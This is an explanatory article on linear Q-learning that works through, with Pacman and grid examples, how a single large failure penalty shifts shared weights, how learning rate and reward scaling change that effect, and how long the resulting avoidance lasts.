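# Large negative rewards in linear Q-learning: how one penalty can dominate the weights, and what scaling the learning rate changes

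## What does a linear Q-learner store, and how does a reward change it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of its basic methods. The agent learns to predict how much reward each available action will bring in the long run, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. In linear Q-learning, each prediction is a weighted sum of a few numbers that describe the situation, and the agent stores only the weights. When a reward differs from the prediction, the agent changes the weights in proportion to the difference. This matters because designers often mark failure with a penalty hundreds of times the size of an everyday reward.

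### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent is in a state s, which is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In the arcade game Pacman, the state includes the positions of Pacman, the ghosts and the remaining food. The agent takes an action a, receives a reward r (a single number, possibly negative) and moves to the next state s′. An episode, such as one game or one landing attempt, ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and no further reward follows. A Pacman game ends when a ghost catches Pacman or when Pacman eats the last food pellet.

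The aim is a large total over time, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still be the best one. Most formulations discount the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 500 on the next step counts in full, and the same penalty ten steps later counts as about 174. A reward of 1 on every step, continuing forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

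The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward expected after taking that action there. Q-learning estimates it assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent with exact Q-values could act greedily, taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state, and would not need to plan.

While the estimates are still rough, always taking the greedy action is risky, because an action that turned out badly on its first trial may never be tried again. The usual remedy is ε-greedy choice. With a small probability ε, the agent picks at random among all the actions, and otherwise it picks the greedy one. If ε is 0.1 and there are four actions, the agent takes the greedy action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. An agent walking along a cliff edge will therefore step over it about once in every forty moves, even with a good estimate of how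 bad the drop is. The agent keeps receiving such penalties for as long as it explores.

### From a table to weights

The simplest Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair, and each update changes one entry. This works on small problems. In *Comparative Study of Reinforcement Learning using Pacman Game*, a student project at Temple University, Theanraj trained a table-based agent that won 75% of its games on a 6 × 6 grid. With the same settings, it won none on a 10 × 6 grid.

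The number of states explains the collapse. In the game Freeway, chickens cross lanes of traffic. If the game is simplified to a grid of 12 rows and 40 columns, two chickens can each be in any of 480 cells, and each cell may or may not hold a car, which makes about 7 × 10¹⁴⁹ states. No agent could visit them all, and no computer could store the table. A table also does not generalise. Weld (2016) points out in *Approximate Q-Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, that a table-based agent that has found one Pacman position to be bad has learned nothing about a nearly identical one.

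Features solve both problems. A feature is a number describing a state and action, and φ(s,a) is the list of all of them. For Freeway six might do: how many rows each chicken still has to cross, and how far away the nearest car is in the row above and the row below each chicken. A short distance to a car above is bad news for moving up and matters less for moving down, so designers commonly give each action its own set of weights. Six features and four actions then need 24 weights in place of the table. The estimated Q-value is the weighted sum

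Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

A Q-table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Useful feature sets are much smaller, so many state-action pairs share each weight. As Weld notes, this lets a few numbers summarize all of the agent's experience, but states that share features may have very different values.

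A small teaching example shows the drawback. An agent moves around a grid with a rewarding goal in the top right corner and, directly below the goal, a terminal cell that gives −1. The features measure only distance to the goal. As the agent learns that moving right from the cell beside the goal is good, the weights for "right" increase. This also raises the estimate for moving right from the cell below that one, where the agent following the final policy moves right into the −1 cell. Adding two features that mark whether the agent is in the goal's row or column improves the policy, although the agent still runs into a wall elsewhere.

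### The update

After each step the agent has a new piece of evidence about the action it just took: the reward it received, plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. This sum is the target. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the target minus the current estimate:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If s′ is terminal, nothing follows it, so that term is zero and δ is simply r − Q(s,a). The update is then

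w ← w + αδφ(s,a)

or, for each weight separately, wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδφᵢ(s,a). Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2*, define the algorithm in the same way, with a learning rate that shrinks over time.

The TD error δ sets the direction and scale of the update. It is positive when the outcome was better than estimated and negative when it was worse. Each weight changes in proportion to its feature value φᵢ, so a feature at 0 leaves its weight unchanged, and a feature at 2 moves its weight twice as far as a feature at 1. Weld informally describes this as "blame the features that were on" after an unexpectedly bad outcome. The learning rate α, also called the step size, multiplies the error. Its value varies a good deal in practice. Weld uses 0.004 in a Pacman example, while Theanraj chose 0.3 for a feature-based agent in the same game.

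Suppose a Freeway agent starts with all its weights at zero and has a feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the chicken crosses the road. The agent moves up from the last row, where the feature is 1, and receives a reward of 10. The estimate was 0 and the episode is over, so δ = 10. With α = 0.5, the weight becomes 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 5. The estimate for moving up from halfway across, where the feature is 0.5, is now 2.5, even if the agent has never moved up from there. With a table, the same reward would have changed only the entry for moving up from the last row.

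Penalties spread in the same way. In a table, a penalty reaches earlier states only through the maximum in the TD error. Suppose one action in s′ leads to failure and another is safe. Once the entry for the failing action is low enough, the maximum is the value of the safe action, and states before s′ keep their values. With shared weights, a penalty can also spread without passing through the maximum. If the features are positive, it lowers the weight of every active feature, which immediately lowers the estimates for all situations with those features, including harmless ones.

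### Why the step is proportional to the error

The update comes from ordinary least-squares fitting. Weld derives it for a single data point with target y and features φ. The squared error, halved for convenience, is

½(y − w·φ)²

Its slope with respect to wᵢ is −(y − w·φ)φᵢ. To reduce the error, we move wᵢ against the slope, so a step of size α adds α(y − w·φ)φᵢ to it. Replacing y with the Q-learning target turns the bracket into δ and gives the update above. An error of 500 therefore moves the weights 500 times as far as an error of 1 with the same features.

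This derivation treats the Q-learning target as a fixed number, even though the target contains an estimate that depends on the weights. Partly for this reason, the theory is weaker for linear Q-learning than for tables. Liu and colleagues prove that the table version converges to the true Q-values, but they prove only that the linear version converges to a bounded region.

Squared error also determines where an estimate settles. Consider an isolated estimate, with one feature equal to 1 that no other situation shares. The update reduces to

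Q ← Q + α(y − Q)

The upward and downward moves cancel on average when Q equals the mean of the targets, so that mean is the fixed point. If α shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far, the estimate is exactly the average of the targets to date. With a constant α, the estimate fluctuates around the mean, and older targets count less because a target from k updates ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ.

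If an action ends the episode with a reward of +1 in 99 tries out of 100 and −500 in the other, its mean reward is 0.99 − 5 = −4.01. When the estimate equals this mean, each ordinary outcome has an error of +5.01, which adds up to +495.99 over 99 tries, and the one penalty has an error of −495.99. The penalty's step is 99 times as long as each ordinary step, so it balances all 99 of them. The estimate of −4.01 is correct for an agent that maximises expected reward, because a 1% chance of −500 contributes −5 to the mean.

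### Why designers make failure expensive

A designer uses reward to tell the agent what to achieve, so if the agent should avoid failure, the reward has to account for failure. Ending the episode on failure may not be enough, because many tasks give a small negative reward at each step to discourage delay, and failing early avoids the remaining ones. If the goal is twenty steps away at −1 per step, without discounting, the agent can expect a return of −20 for reaching it and close to 0 for failing immediately. The penalty for failure has to be large enough to make failing worse than reaching the goal. It also has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by taking risks, so it must be large when risky actions usually succeed.

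Standard tasks follow this pattern. In *pacman.py*, the game code for a set of teaching projects from the University of California, Berkeley, DeNero and Klein deduct 500 points when a ghost catches Pacman and add 500 for clearing the board. Two more examples come from Gymnasium, a library of standard test environments. In *Cliff Walking*, the agent crosses a small grid along the edge of a cliff, and in *Lunar Lander*, it lands a spacecraft on a pad.

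| Task | Ordinary rewards | Failure | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | −1 per move, +10 per food pellet | −500 | The game ends |
| Cliff Walking | −1 per step | −100 | The agent returns to the start and the episode continues |
| Lunar Lander | −0.3 per frame for the main engine, −0.03 for a side engine, plus terms for position, speed and tilt | −100 | The episode ends |

The large penalty is 500 times the points deducted for a move in Pacman, 100 times those for a step in Cliff Walking, and more than 300 times those for a frame of main-engine thrust in Lunar Lander. Unlike the penalized events in the other two, falling off the cliff does not end the episode, so the TD error after a fall includes the discounted estimate for the starting cell as well as the −100.

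The exact reward values are partly a matter of convention. DTU's *Week 1*, course material from the Technical University of Denmark, repeats the Pacman rewards and calls them an arbitrary choice. The penalty for failure sets how bad failure is compared with everything else, as the designer intended. Through δ, it also sets how far the weights move on the step when failure happens, which the designer may not have considered.

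Pacman can be caught only once per game, after any number of moves at −1 and pellets at +10, but the penalty is common over a whole training run. When Theanraj trained a neural-network version with the same rewards, 1,494 of its 3,000 training games ended in a loss. After each loss, a tabular Q-learner would at first change only the entry for the fatal move. A linear learner has no such entry, so the penalty changes weights that also hold what it has learned about finding food and getting around the maze. A reward hundreds of times larger than the rest can therefore change that learning too.

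## How far can one large penalty move the weights?

After a single fatal move in Pacman, a linear Q-learning agent with a small learning rate becomes warier of ghosts, as the designer intended, but one with a larger learning rate learns to avoid food. Klein, Abbeel and Dragan use this move to teach linear Q-learning at Berkeley in *Reinforcement Learning II*, and Weichert (2026) gives the full numbers in University of Washington slides of the same name.

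### The fatal move

The agent has two features. The food feature is 1 divided by the distance to the nearest food after the move, so a value of 0.5 means that food is two steps away. The ghost feature measures how close the nearest ghost is, and its value here is 1.0. (Weld's slides define it as a distance, but with a negative weight that would make the agent prefer nearby ghosts.) The weights are 4.0 for food and −1.0 for ghosts, so the estimate for moving north is

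Q = 4.0 × 0.5 − 1.0 × 1.0 = 1

Pacman moves north, a ghost catches it, and the game ends with a reward of −500. No future reward follows, so the TD error is δ = −500 − 1 = −501. Weichert uses a learning rate of about 0.004, which gives

food weight: 4.0 + 0.004 × (−501) × 0.5 ≈ 3.0

ghost weight: −1.0 + 0.004 × (−501) × 1.0 ≈ −3.0

The ghost weight moves twice as far because its feature is twice as large. The food did not kill Pacman, but its weight still falls by a quarter because the update contains no information about causes. An ordinary move with the same features and an error of −1 would have lowered the food weight by only 0.002.

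### Larger learning rates

For any learning rate, the weights after this death are 4.0 − 250.5α for food and −1.0 − 501α for ghosts.

| Learning rate α | Food weight | Ghost weight | New estimate for the fatal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the death | 4.00 | −1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.004 | 3.00 | −3.00 | −1.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.50 | −6.01 | −5.3 |
| 0.016 | −0.01 | −9.02 | −9.0 |
| 0.1 | −21.05 | −51.10 | −61.6 |
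| 0.2 | −46.10 | −101.20 | −124.3 |
| 0.8 | −196.40 | −401.80 | −500.0 |

The food weight reaches zero at α = 4.0/250.5, or just under 0.016. At higher learning rates, the weight becomes negative, so being close to food lowers the agent's estimated Q-value.

At α = 0.8 the new estimate for the fatal move is exactly −500. The update changes that estimate by αδ(0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.25αδ, so a learning rate of 1/1.25 = 0.8 removes the whole error in one step, and any larger rate overshoots. Earlier learning contributes only 4.0 to the new food weight of −196.4 and −1.0 to the new ghost weight of −401.8. The two weights are therefore almost proportional to the features of the fatal move, and the agent ranks other moves mainly by how little their features resemble those of the fatal move.

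The value −500 may be wrong even for the fatal move. In *Source code for irlc.pacman.gamestate*, DeNero and Klein let a ghost choose at random among its available moves. If the ghost would catch Pacman only one time in three after this move, the penalty should contribute about −167 to the Q-value, but a learning rate of 0.8 sets the estimate to the outcome of a single try.

### Which move the agent takes next

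Suppose in a later game the agent chooses between two moves. One brings it right next to food, with a food feature of 1.0, and the other leads away, with a food feature of 0.2. The nearest ghost is far off in both cases, with a ghost feature of 0.1. With the weights from before the death, the estimates are 3.9 for the move toward food and 0.7 for the move away.

After an update with α = 0.004, the two estimates are 2.7 and 0.3, and the agent still goes for the food. After an update with α = 0.1, they are −26.2 and −9.3, and it goes the other way. Because the ghost features are equal for both actions, the gap between the estimates is always 0.8 times the food weight, so the choice reverses when the food weight changes sign, at a learning rate of 0.016. An agent that keeps avoiding food cannot win, because winning requires clearing the board.

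When α is below 0.016, the death reduces how much danger the agent accepts for food. The penalty is meant to cause some reduction. Before the death, an increase of 0.1 in the food feature offset an increase of 0.4 in the ghost feature. Afterwards, it offsets an increase of about 0.1 if α = 0.004, and about 0.025 if α = 0.01.

The small learning rate also has a drawback. With α = 0.004, the update removes only 0.5% of the error, so the agent values the fatal move at about −1.5 even though it has just seen an outcome of −500. That is enough to change some choices. Before the update, the agent preferred the fatal move, valued at 1.0, to the quiet move away from food, valued at 0.7. Now it prefers the quiet move, valued at 0.3. But if the only safe option is a long detour that it values at −5, it will walk into the ghost again.

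With these two features, no learning rate avoids both problems in a single update. The estimate for the fatal move falls by 2.5 points for each point the update takes off the food weight. The food weight starts at 4.0, so it reaches zero when the estimate has fallen by 10, to −9. This limit is the same for any penalty size, because a larger penalty only reaches it at a smaller learning rate. Repeated deaths can push the estimate lower while the food weight stays positive only if ordinary rewards restore the food weight in between.

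### How the penalty spreads to other moves

The same calculation works for any state-action pair x. The update adds αδφ(fatal) to the weights, and the estimate for x is the weighted sum of its own features, so

new Q(x) = Q(x) + αδ φ(x)·φ(fatal)

The last factor is the overlap between the two pairs, found by multiplying each feature of x by the same feature of the fatal pair and adding the results. For the move toward food above, the overlap is 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.6. With α = 0.1, the move's estimate changes by 0.1 × (−501) × 0.6, or about −30.

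| Move | Food feature | Ghost feature | Overlap with fatal move | Estimate before | After, α = 0.004 | After, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal move | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −61.6 |
| Toward food, ghost far off | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 2.7 | −26.2 |
| Away from food, ghost far off | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −9.3 |
| Toward food, no ghost at all | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −21.1 |
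| Toward food, ghost close | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −72.2 |

The fourth move's estimate falls by 25 points at the larger learning rate, even though the move involves no ghost. The fifth move's estimate falls further than the fatal move's because its food feature is larger. At α = 0.8, the fifth move's estimate would end at −598, which is worse than the penalty for dying.

*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) proves the general form of this rule for updates averaged over many experiences. The rule is exact for linear Q-learning, and the overlaps stay the same throughout training because they depend only on the features.

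In a table, the fatal pair has a single feature, equal to 1, which it shares with no other pair. Its entry falls from 1 to −49.1 with α = 0.1, and to −500 with α = 1. No other entry changes in either case, but a table also does not generalise. Kang writes in lecture slides from Seoul National University that letting one update change many values makes learning potentially more powerful, but also harder to manage and understand.

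How far a penalty spreads depends on how the designer scales the features. DeNero and Klein set a default learning rate of 0.2 in *qlearningAgents.py*, which would leave a food weight of −46.1 in the example above. But in *featureExtractors.py* they divide every feature by 10, which makes every overlap 100 times smaller, so a learning rate of 0.2 moves the estimates only as far as 0.002 would with the original features. They also scale the distance to food to stay below 1, because otherwise, according to a comment in the code, the update "will diverge wildly".

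Three other details of that code affect what a death changes:

- One feature, the bias, is always on, and after the division it equals 0.1. Any two moves therefore overlap by at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and a death with an error of −500 lowers the estimate for every move in the game by at least 0.2 × 500 × 0.01 = 1.
- The feature for eating food is on only when no ghost is one step away. A death beside a ghost therefore leaves its weight alone.
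- The other food feature measures distance, so it is large when food is far away. A death lowers its weight, which makes distant food look worse and pushes the agent slightly toward food, the opposite of what happens in the lecture example.

Giving each action its own weights also limits how far the penalty's effect spreads. If the fatal move was north, only the weights for north change. With α = 0.1, the estimate for a move north that ends next to food, with the ghost far off, would still fall to −26.2, but a move south with the same features would keep its old estimate. The agent would avoid going north for food anywhere in the maze but still go south for it.

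Overlap also makes learning harder to guarantee. Achiam and colleagues give conditions under which the average update always shrinks the largest error in the estimates. If the agent visits all pairs equally often and γ = 0.99, one condition is that a pair's overlaps with all other pairs add up to at most 0.5% of its overlap with itself. In the table above, the fatal move's overlap with a single harmless move toward food is already 48% of its overlap with itself. Linear methods often work without meeting this condition, which Achiam and colleagues call extremely restrictive, so violating it does not mean that learning will fail. The condition does support their weaker conclusion that stable learning becomes less likely as pairs overlap more.

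In a neural network, the features change during training, and the rule holds only approximately. The gradient of the estimate, which lists how sensitive it is to each parameter, takes the place of φ. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call the overlap between two gradients interference. On three Atari games, including *Ms. Pac-Man*, they measured how much an update on one state changed the error on states up to 30 steps away. The effect in Q-learning was less than a tenth of the effect when the same kind of network learned from fixed targets. They conclude that networks trained by Q-learning tend toward low interference and often memorise instead of generalising. A linear learner cannot develop low interference during training, because its features are fixed.

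Very wide networks come closer to the linear case. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) shows that the gradient overlaps stay constant during training in the infinite-width limit. It also cites an argument by Lyle and colleagues that reducing large TD errors can interfere strongly with other estimates, as the Pacman update does.

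### Multiplying every reward by the same number

Dividing all rewards by 500 to shrink the −500 penalty does not change how a linear Q-learner behaves if all its weights start at zero. The reward for death becomes −1, and the reward for a move becomes −0.002.

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number c, and that up to some step every weight is c times what it would have been. Then every estimate is also c times as large, including the highest estimate in the next state. The new TD error is

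cr + γc max Q(s′,a′) − cQ(s,a) = cδ

Both sets of weights start at zero, so the new weights are initially c times the originals. Each update then adds αcδφ(s,a), which is c times the original update, so the weights stay c times the originals throughout. Multiplying all estimates by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the agent makes the same greedy choices. With the same random exploration, it also has the same experiences.

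If all the Pacman agent's rewards had been 500 times smaller from the start, it would still avoid food after the death. Its weights before the death would have been 0.008 and −0.002 instead of 4.0 and −1.0. With α = 0.1, the update would then give −0.0421 and −0.1022, which are the earlier −21.05 and −51.10 divided by 500. Rescaling can look more useful than this because the weights before the death are not zero. If the agent kept its weights of 4.0 and −1.0 but received a penalty of only 1, δ would be −2 and the food weight would fall only to 3.9. That comparison is misleading because the agent learned those weights from rewards on the old scale.

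The argument requires that all rewards share one multiplier, that this multiplier stay constant over time, and that the learning rate not depend on the size of the rewards or errors. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately break the second requirement by multiplying rewards by a number that grows slowly during training, which gives recent experience more influence. Across 30 Atari games, this improved a neural-network Q-learner's performance by 11.5%. They agree that a single positive multiplier leaves the best policy the same, but argue that updates in a network grow roughly with the square of the reward scale, because the gradient of the estimate grows along with the error. In a linear learner that gradient is φ, which stays fixed, so updates grow only in proportion to the rewards.

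What does matter is the size of the penalty relative to ordinary rewards. With α = 0.1 and the original weights, a penalty of size L gives a food weight of

4.0 − 0.05(L + 1)

This is 1.45 for a penalty of L = 50, zero for L = 79, and −21.05 for L = 500. The 4.0 comes from ordinary rewards, so if those rewards and the weights learned from them were ten times larger, it would reach zero at L = 790.

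The same imbalance appears in practical tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) describes an electricity grid that has energy costs at every step and penalties orders of magnitude larger than usual at steps with line failures. If a linear Q-learner were trained on those rewards, measuring costs in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would shrink every update but would not change the imbalance.

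*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) addresses this problem in language models trained to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. The user sets a required accuracy. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1 at a required accuracy of 50%, −9 at 90% and −99 at 99%. One model handles all these settings with the same parameters, so the strictest settings can dominate its updates. He et al. point out that multiplying all rewards by the same factor would leave the settings' relative influence unchanged, so they use a smaller factor for stricter settings. Within each setting, all rewards shrink by the same factor, so the best decision stays the same.

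That solution requires settings that can be separated. In Pacman, the penalty for dying and the reward for food affect the same decision, often on the same move. Shrinking only the penalty would reduce its effect on the weights, but it would also change how much risk the agent should take for a pellet.

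## How long does the effect last, and does the agent correct it?

If a penalty occurs only once, the agent removes a fixed fraction of the resulting error each time it takes the same action again, so it recovers if it keeps choosing that action. If it starts avoiding the action, recovery may take thousands of steps or never happen.

### One feature and one freak penalty

Suppose an action has a single feature, equal to 1, that no other action shares. The action always ends the episode with a reward of 0, except that a freak event once brings a penalty of L = 1,000. The estimate was 0, so the penalty moves it to −αL. Every later visit has a target of 0 and removes a fraction α of the remaining error. After k more visits, the estimate is

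−αL(1 − α)ᵏ

| Learning rate α | Estimate just after the penalty | Visits to halve the error | Visits until the estimate is within 1 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −500 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | −100 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.01 | −10 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.001 | −1 | 693 | 0 |

A smaller learning rate makes the error smaller but longer-lasting, and the two changes cancel exactly. At the first visit after the penalty the estimate is αL too low, at the second αL(1 − α), and so on. Over all later visits, these deviations add up to

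αL[1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = αL × 1/α = L

The deviations total 1,000 at every learning rate in the table. The same result follows without the series. Each visit raises the estimate by α times the current deviation, and these rises must add up to the original drop of αL, so the deviations must add up to L.

The effect of a larger penalty lasts only slightly longer. At α = 0.1, the estimate takes 22 more visits to come within 1 of the true value after a penalty of 10,000 than after one of 1,000, because 22 visits shrink any error about tenfold.

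The ordinary rewards do not have to be 0. Compare two runs with the same visits and the same rewards, except that one run includes the penalty. Ordinary rewards change both estimates equally, so the gap between the runs still shrinks by a factor of 1 − α per visit. (If the penalty recurs with some probability p, part of the drop is correct and should not fade.)

With a learning rate of 1/n at the nth visit, the estimate is a plain average, so a penalty of 1,000 still lowers it by 1 after 1,000 visits. The deviation after n visits is L/n, and the sum of these deviations grows without limit, though ever more slowly. Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2025), in *The case for and against fixed step-size*, nevertheless prefer a shrinking rate for reinforcement learning. They show that with a small fixed rate α, the influence of the starting weights decays geometrically, but the weights typically settle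 around a point whose distance from the correct one is proportional to α.

### Several features

The same accounting works for many features if the agent follows a fixed policy. Let φ be the features of the current state-action pair and φ′ those of the next one, with φ′ = 0 if the episode has ended. The update is

w ← w + α(r + γφ′·w − φ·w)φ

Collecting the terms that contain w gives

w ← Mw + αrφ, where M = I − αφ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ

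Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the weights as they are. The rest of M computes one number, (φ − γφ′)·w, and subtracts α times that number times φ from the weights. Starting from zero, the weights after n steps are

w = αr₁Mₙ…M₂φ₁ + αr₂Mₙ…M₃φ₂ + … + αrₙφₙ

Each reward enters the weights once, as the learning rate times the reward times the features of that step. Each later step multiplies this contribution by a matrix specific to that step, and the weights are the sum of what remains. Because the matrices contain no rewards, a penalty of 500 fades at the same rate as a reward of 1 received on the same step, and its contribution stays 500 times as large.

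*On the Stability of Random Matrix Product with Markovian Noise* (Durmus, Moulines and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this kind for the distance between the weights and their fixed point. It proves that, for a fixed policy and a small enough learning rate, the product of matrices shrinks exponentially on average. The proof assumes, among other things, that no feature is redundant and that the agent's experience settles into a stable long-run pattern.

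The error can shrink slowly because the penalty also lowers the estimate in the target. In a task that never ends, with one feature that always equals 1, the matrix is the single number 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.99 for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. A freak penalty of 1,000 again lowers the estimate by 100, but the error now takes 459 steps to fall below 1, compared with 44 before. The deviations add up to L/(1 − γ), or 10,000, again at any learning rate.

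Visits also correct only some combinations of weights. The Pacman death with α = 0.1 lowered the food weight by 25.05 and the ghost weight by 50.1. If γ = 0 and the agent then repeatedly moves toward food with a ghost far off, where the food feature is 1.0 and the ghost feature is 0.1, the estimate for this move starts 30.1 lower than it would have been without the death. The visits gradually close this gap, but each one moves the food weight ten times as far as the ghost weight. When the gap has closed, the food weight is 4.7 higher than it would have been without the death, and the ghost weight is still 47.1 lower. These errors cancel in the estimate for the practised move, but they leave the estimate for the fatal move 44.8 too low.

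In Q-learning, φ′ is the feature vector of the next action with the highest estimated value, and a large penalty can change which action that is. The formula still describes the steps that occurred, but the matrices would have been different without the penalty. The result of Durmus and colleagues therefore does not apply directly to Q-learning.

### How the penalty reaches earlier states

The discounted estimate in the target spreads a penalty to earlier states. Suppose a tabular agent passes through three states in a row, with one action in each, rewards of 0, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. A one-off penalty of 1,000 on the last step lowers the last entry to −100. In the next episode, the middle entry has a TD error of 0.9 × (−100) = −90 and falls to −9. One episode later, the first entry falls to −0.81. If the penalty came in every episode, the three entries would settle at −810, −900 and −1,000.

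Eligibility traces spread the error faster. They keep a fading record of recent features, so one TD error also changes the weights of earlier states. The record fades by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the freak penalty would immediately lower the three entries by 66, 81 and 100. In *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning*, van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues (2015) warn that a large λ combined with a large learning rate can easily make the most common version of these traces diverge, even on simple tasks.

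In tabular Q-learning, the maximum in the target blocks this spread if a safe action exists. With a safe action worth 5 in the last state, the middle state's target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 whether the failing action's entry is −100 or −1,000. The penalty affects the middle state only if the failing action's entry was higher than the safe one's beforehand. If it was 8, the maximum drops from 8 to 5, which eventually lowers the middle entry by 2.7. A larger penalty would not lower it further.

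This block requires a safe action and an update that assumes the agent will take it. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, instead uses the next action the agent actually takes, including random ones. If the failing action always gives a reward of −1,000 and the agent picks it on 5% of visits, the last state's average value is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −45.25, which Sarsa passes back to the middle state.

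Shared weights weaken the block because the penalty also lowers the safe action's estimate. In a state where Pacman can choose between the fatal move and the harmless move toward food with a ghost far off, the death at α = 0.1 lowers the highest estimate from 3.9 to −26.2.

This can even make the damage grow for a while. Consider the move that leads into this state, with food close and no ghost at all. The death has lowered its estimate from 4.0 to −21.1. If the agent now makes this move and receives the usual −1, with γ = 0.9, the TD error is

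−1 + 0.9 × (−26.2) − (−21.1) ≈ −3.5

The agent has made an uneventful move toward food, and the update lowers the food weight more than it would have without the death. Before the death, the same move would have had an error of −1.5.

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, call this kind of spread "leakage propagation". They trained networks to predict the value of positions in small mazes, where values change sharply at the walls. Most errors stayed close to the walls when the networks learned from complete observed returns, but errors spread far into neighbouring rooms when the networks learned from their own next-state estimates, as in TD learning.

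They also derive how far an error travels along a simple chain of states in which every reward is 0. The agent steps away from the first state with probability u, which is below one half, and otherwise steps back toward it. If the approximation forces an error e at the first state, the error s steps away is eρˢ, with

ρ = [1 − √(1 − 4u(1 − u)γ²)] / (2uγ)

For u = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, ρ is 0.73, and about 5% of the error remains ten steps away. For γ = 0.99, about 64% remains. The chain has a fixed policy and takes no maximum over actions, so these numbers describe how the error spreads when nothing blocks it.

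### An agent that stays away

All the recovery times above are measured in visits. Suppose the agent can also choose a second action, whose value it correctly estimates as −1. The first action is worth 0, but after the freak penalty with α = 0.1 the agent estimates its value as −100, so it prefers the second.

With ε-greedy choice and ε = 0.1, the agent now takes the first action on only 5% of steps, so the 44 visits needed to bring the estimate above −1 take about 880 steps. During those steps the agent takes the worse action about 836 times, compared with about 44 times without the penalty.

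Reducing the learning rate to 0.01 makes the avoidance last longer, about 4,600 steps for 230 visits. The avoidance lasts longest near α = 0.0027, at about 7,360 steps. Below α = 0.001, the estimate never falls to −1, so the agent never switches to the alternative. A smaller learning rate prevents the mistake only if it keeps the estimate above the alternative's. Otherwise, it can prolong the mistake.

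Many designers reduce ε during training. If ε shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, the expected number of exploratory visits grows only with the logarithm of t. Getting 44 such visits would require t to grow by a factor of about 10³⁸. With no exploration at all, the estimate stays at −100 unless the alternative's estimate falls even lower.

An action's estimated value can recover without the agent trying it again, because updates from similar actions can restore some of the weights they share. This can help after a freak penalty, but it can also undo a correctly low estimate for a dangerous action.

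### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this trap the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, hot or cold. Denrell and March argue that any process that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and new ones. People and organisations can therefore seem to dislike risk when they have only learned from skewed experience.

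Denrell and March find that slower adaptation reduces the bias but means staying longer with options that really are poor. The example above only partly supports their finding. Slower learning makes the agent less likely to reject an action after one bad outcome, but if it does reject the action, it takes longer to return to it.

The bias can arise even when the agent does not avoid an action completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The final average is −0.141 in expectation and is negative in 58.7% of cases, because a low early average is followed by fewer payoffs that could correct it. Denrell proves the same bias for learners with a fixed learning rate. The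 proof uses the fact that an old estimate keeps a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n more payoffs, which is the decay factor from the one-feature example. For plain averages, the bias disappears as samples accumulate, so an agent that keeps exploring will eventually correct it.

A similar bias appears in bandits, which are problems with repeated choices and no changing state. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that an option's average returns to the true mean after lucky early draws but tends to stay too low after unlucky ones. In reply, *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) points out that this analysis covers a fixed option at a fixed time. The bias can be positive if the analyst picks the option because its average is high, or stops when the results look good. Q-learning similarly selects the highest estimate in the next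 state, so its targets may be too high even while its estimates of avoided actions are too low.

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) tests the effect in ε-greedy learners that average their rewards. One action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both have the same expected value. If ε shrinks to zero slowly enough that exploration never stops, the probability of choosing the safe action approaches 1. In simulations, the preference for safety also lasts a long time when the risky action is slightly better, with rewards drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.2. The proof assumes that the risky action's rewards are symmetric, so it doesn't cover a rare large penalty, but simulations with skewed rewards also produced risk aversion.

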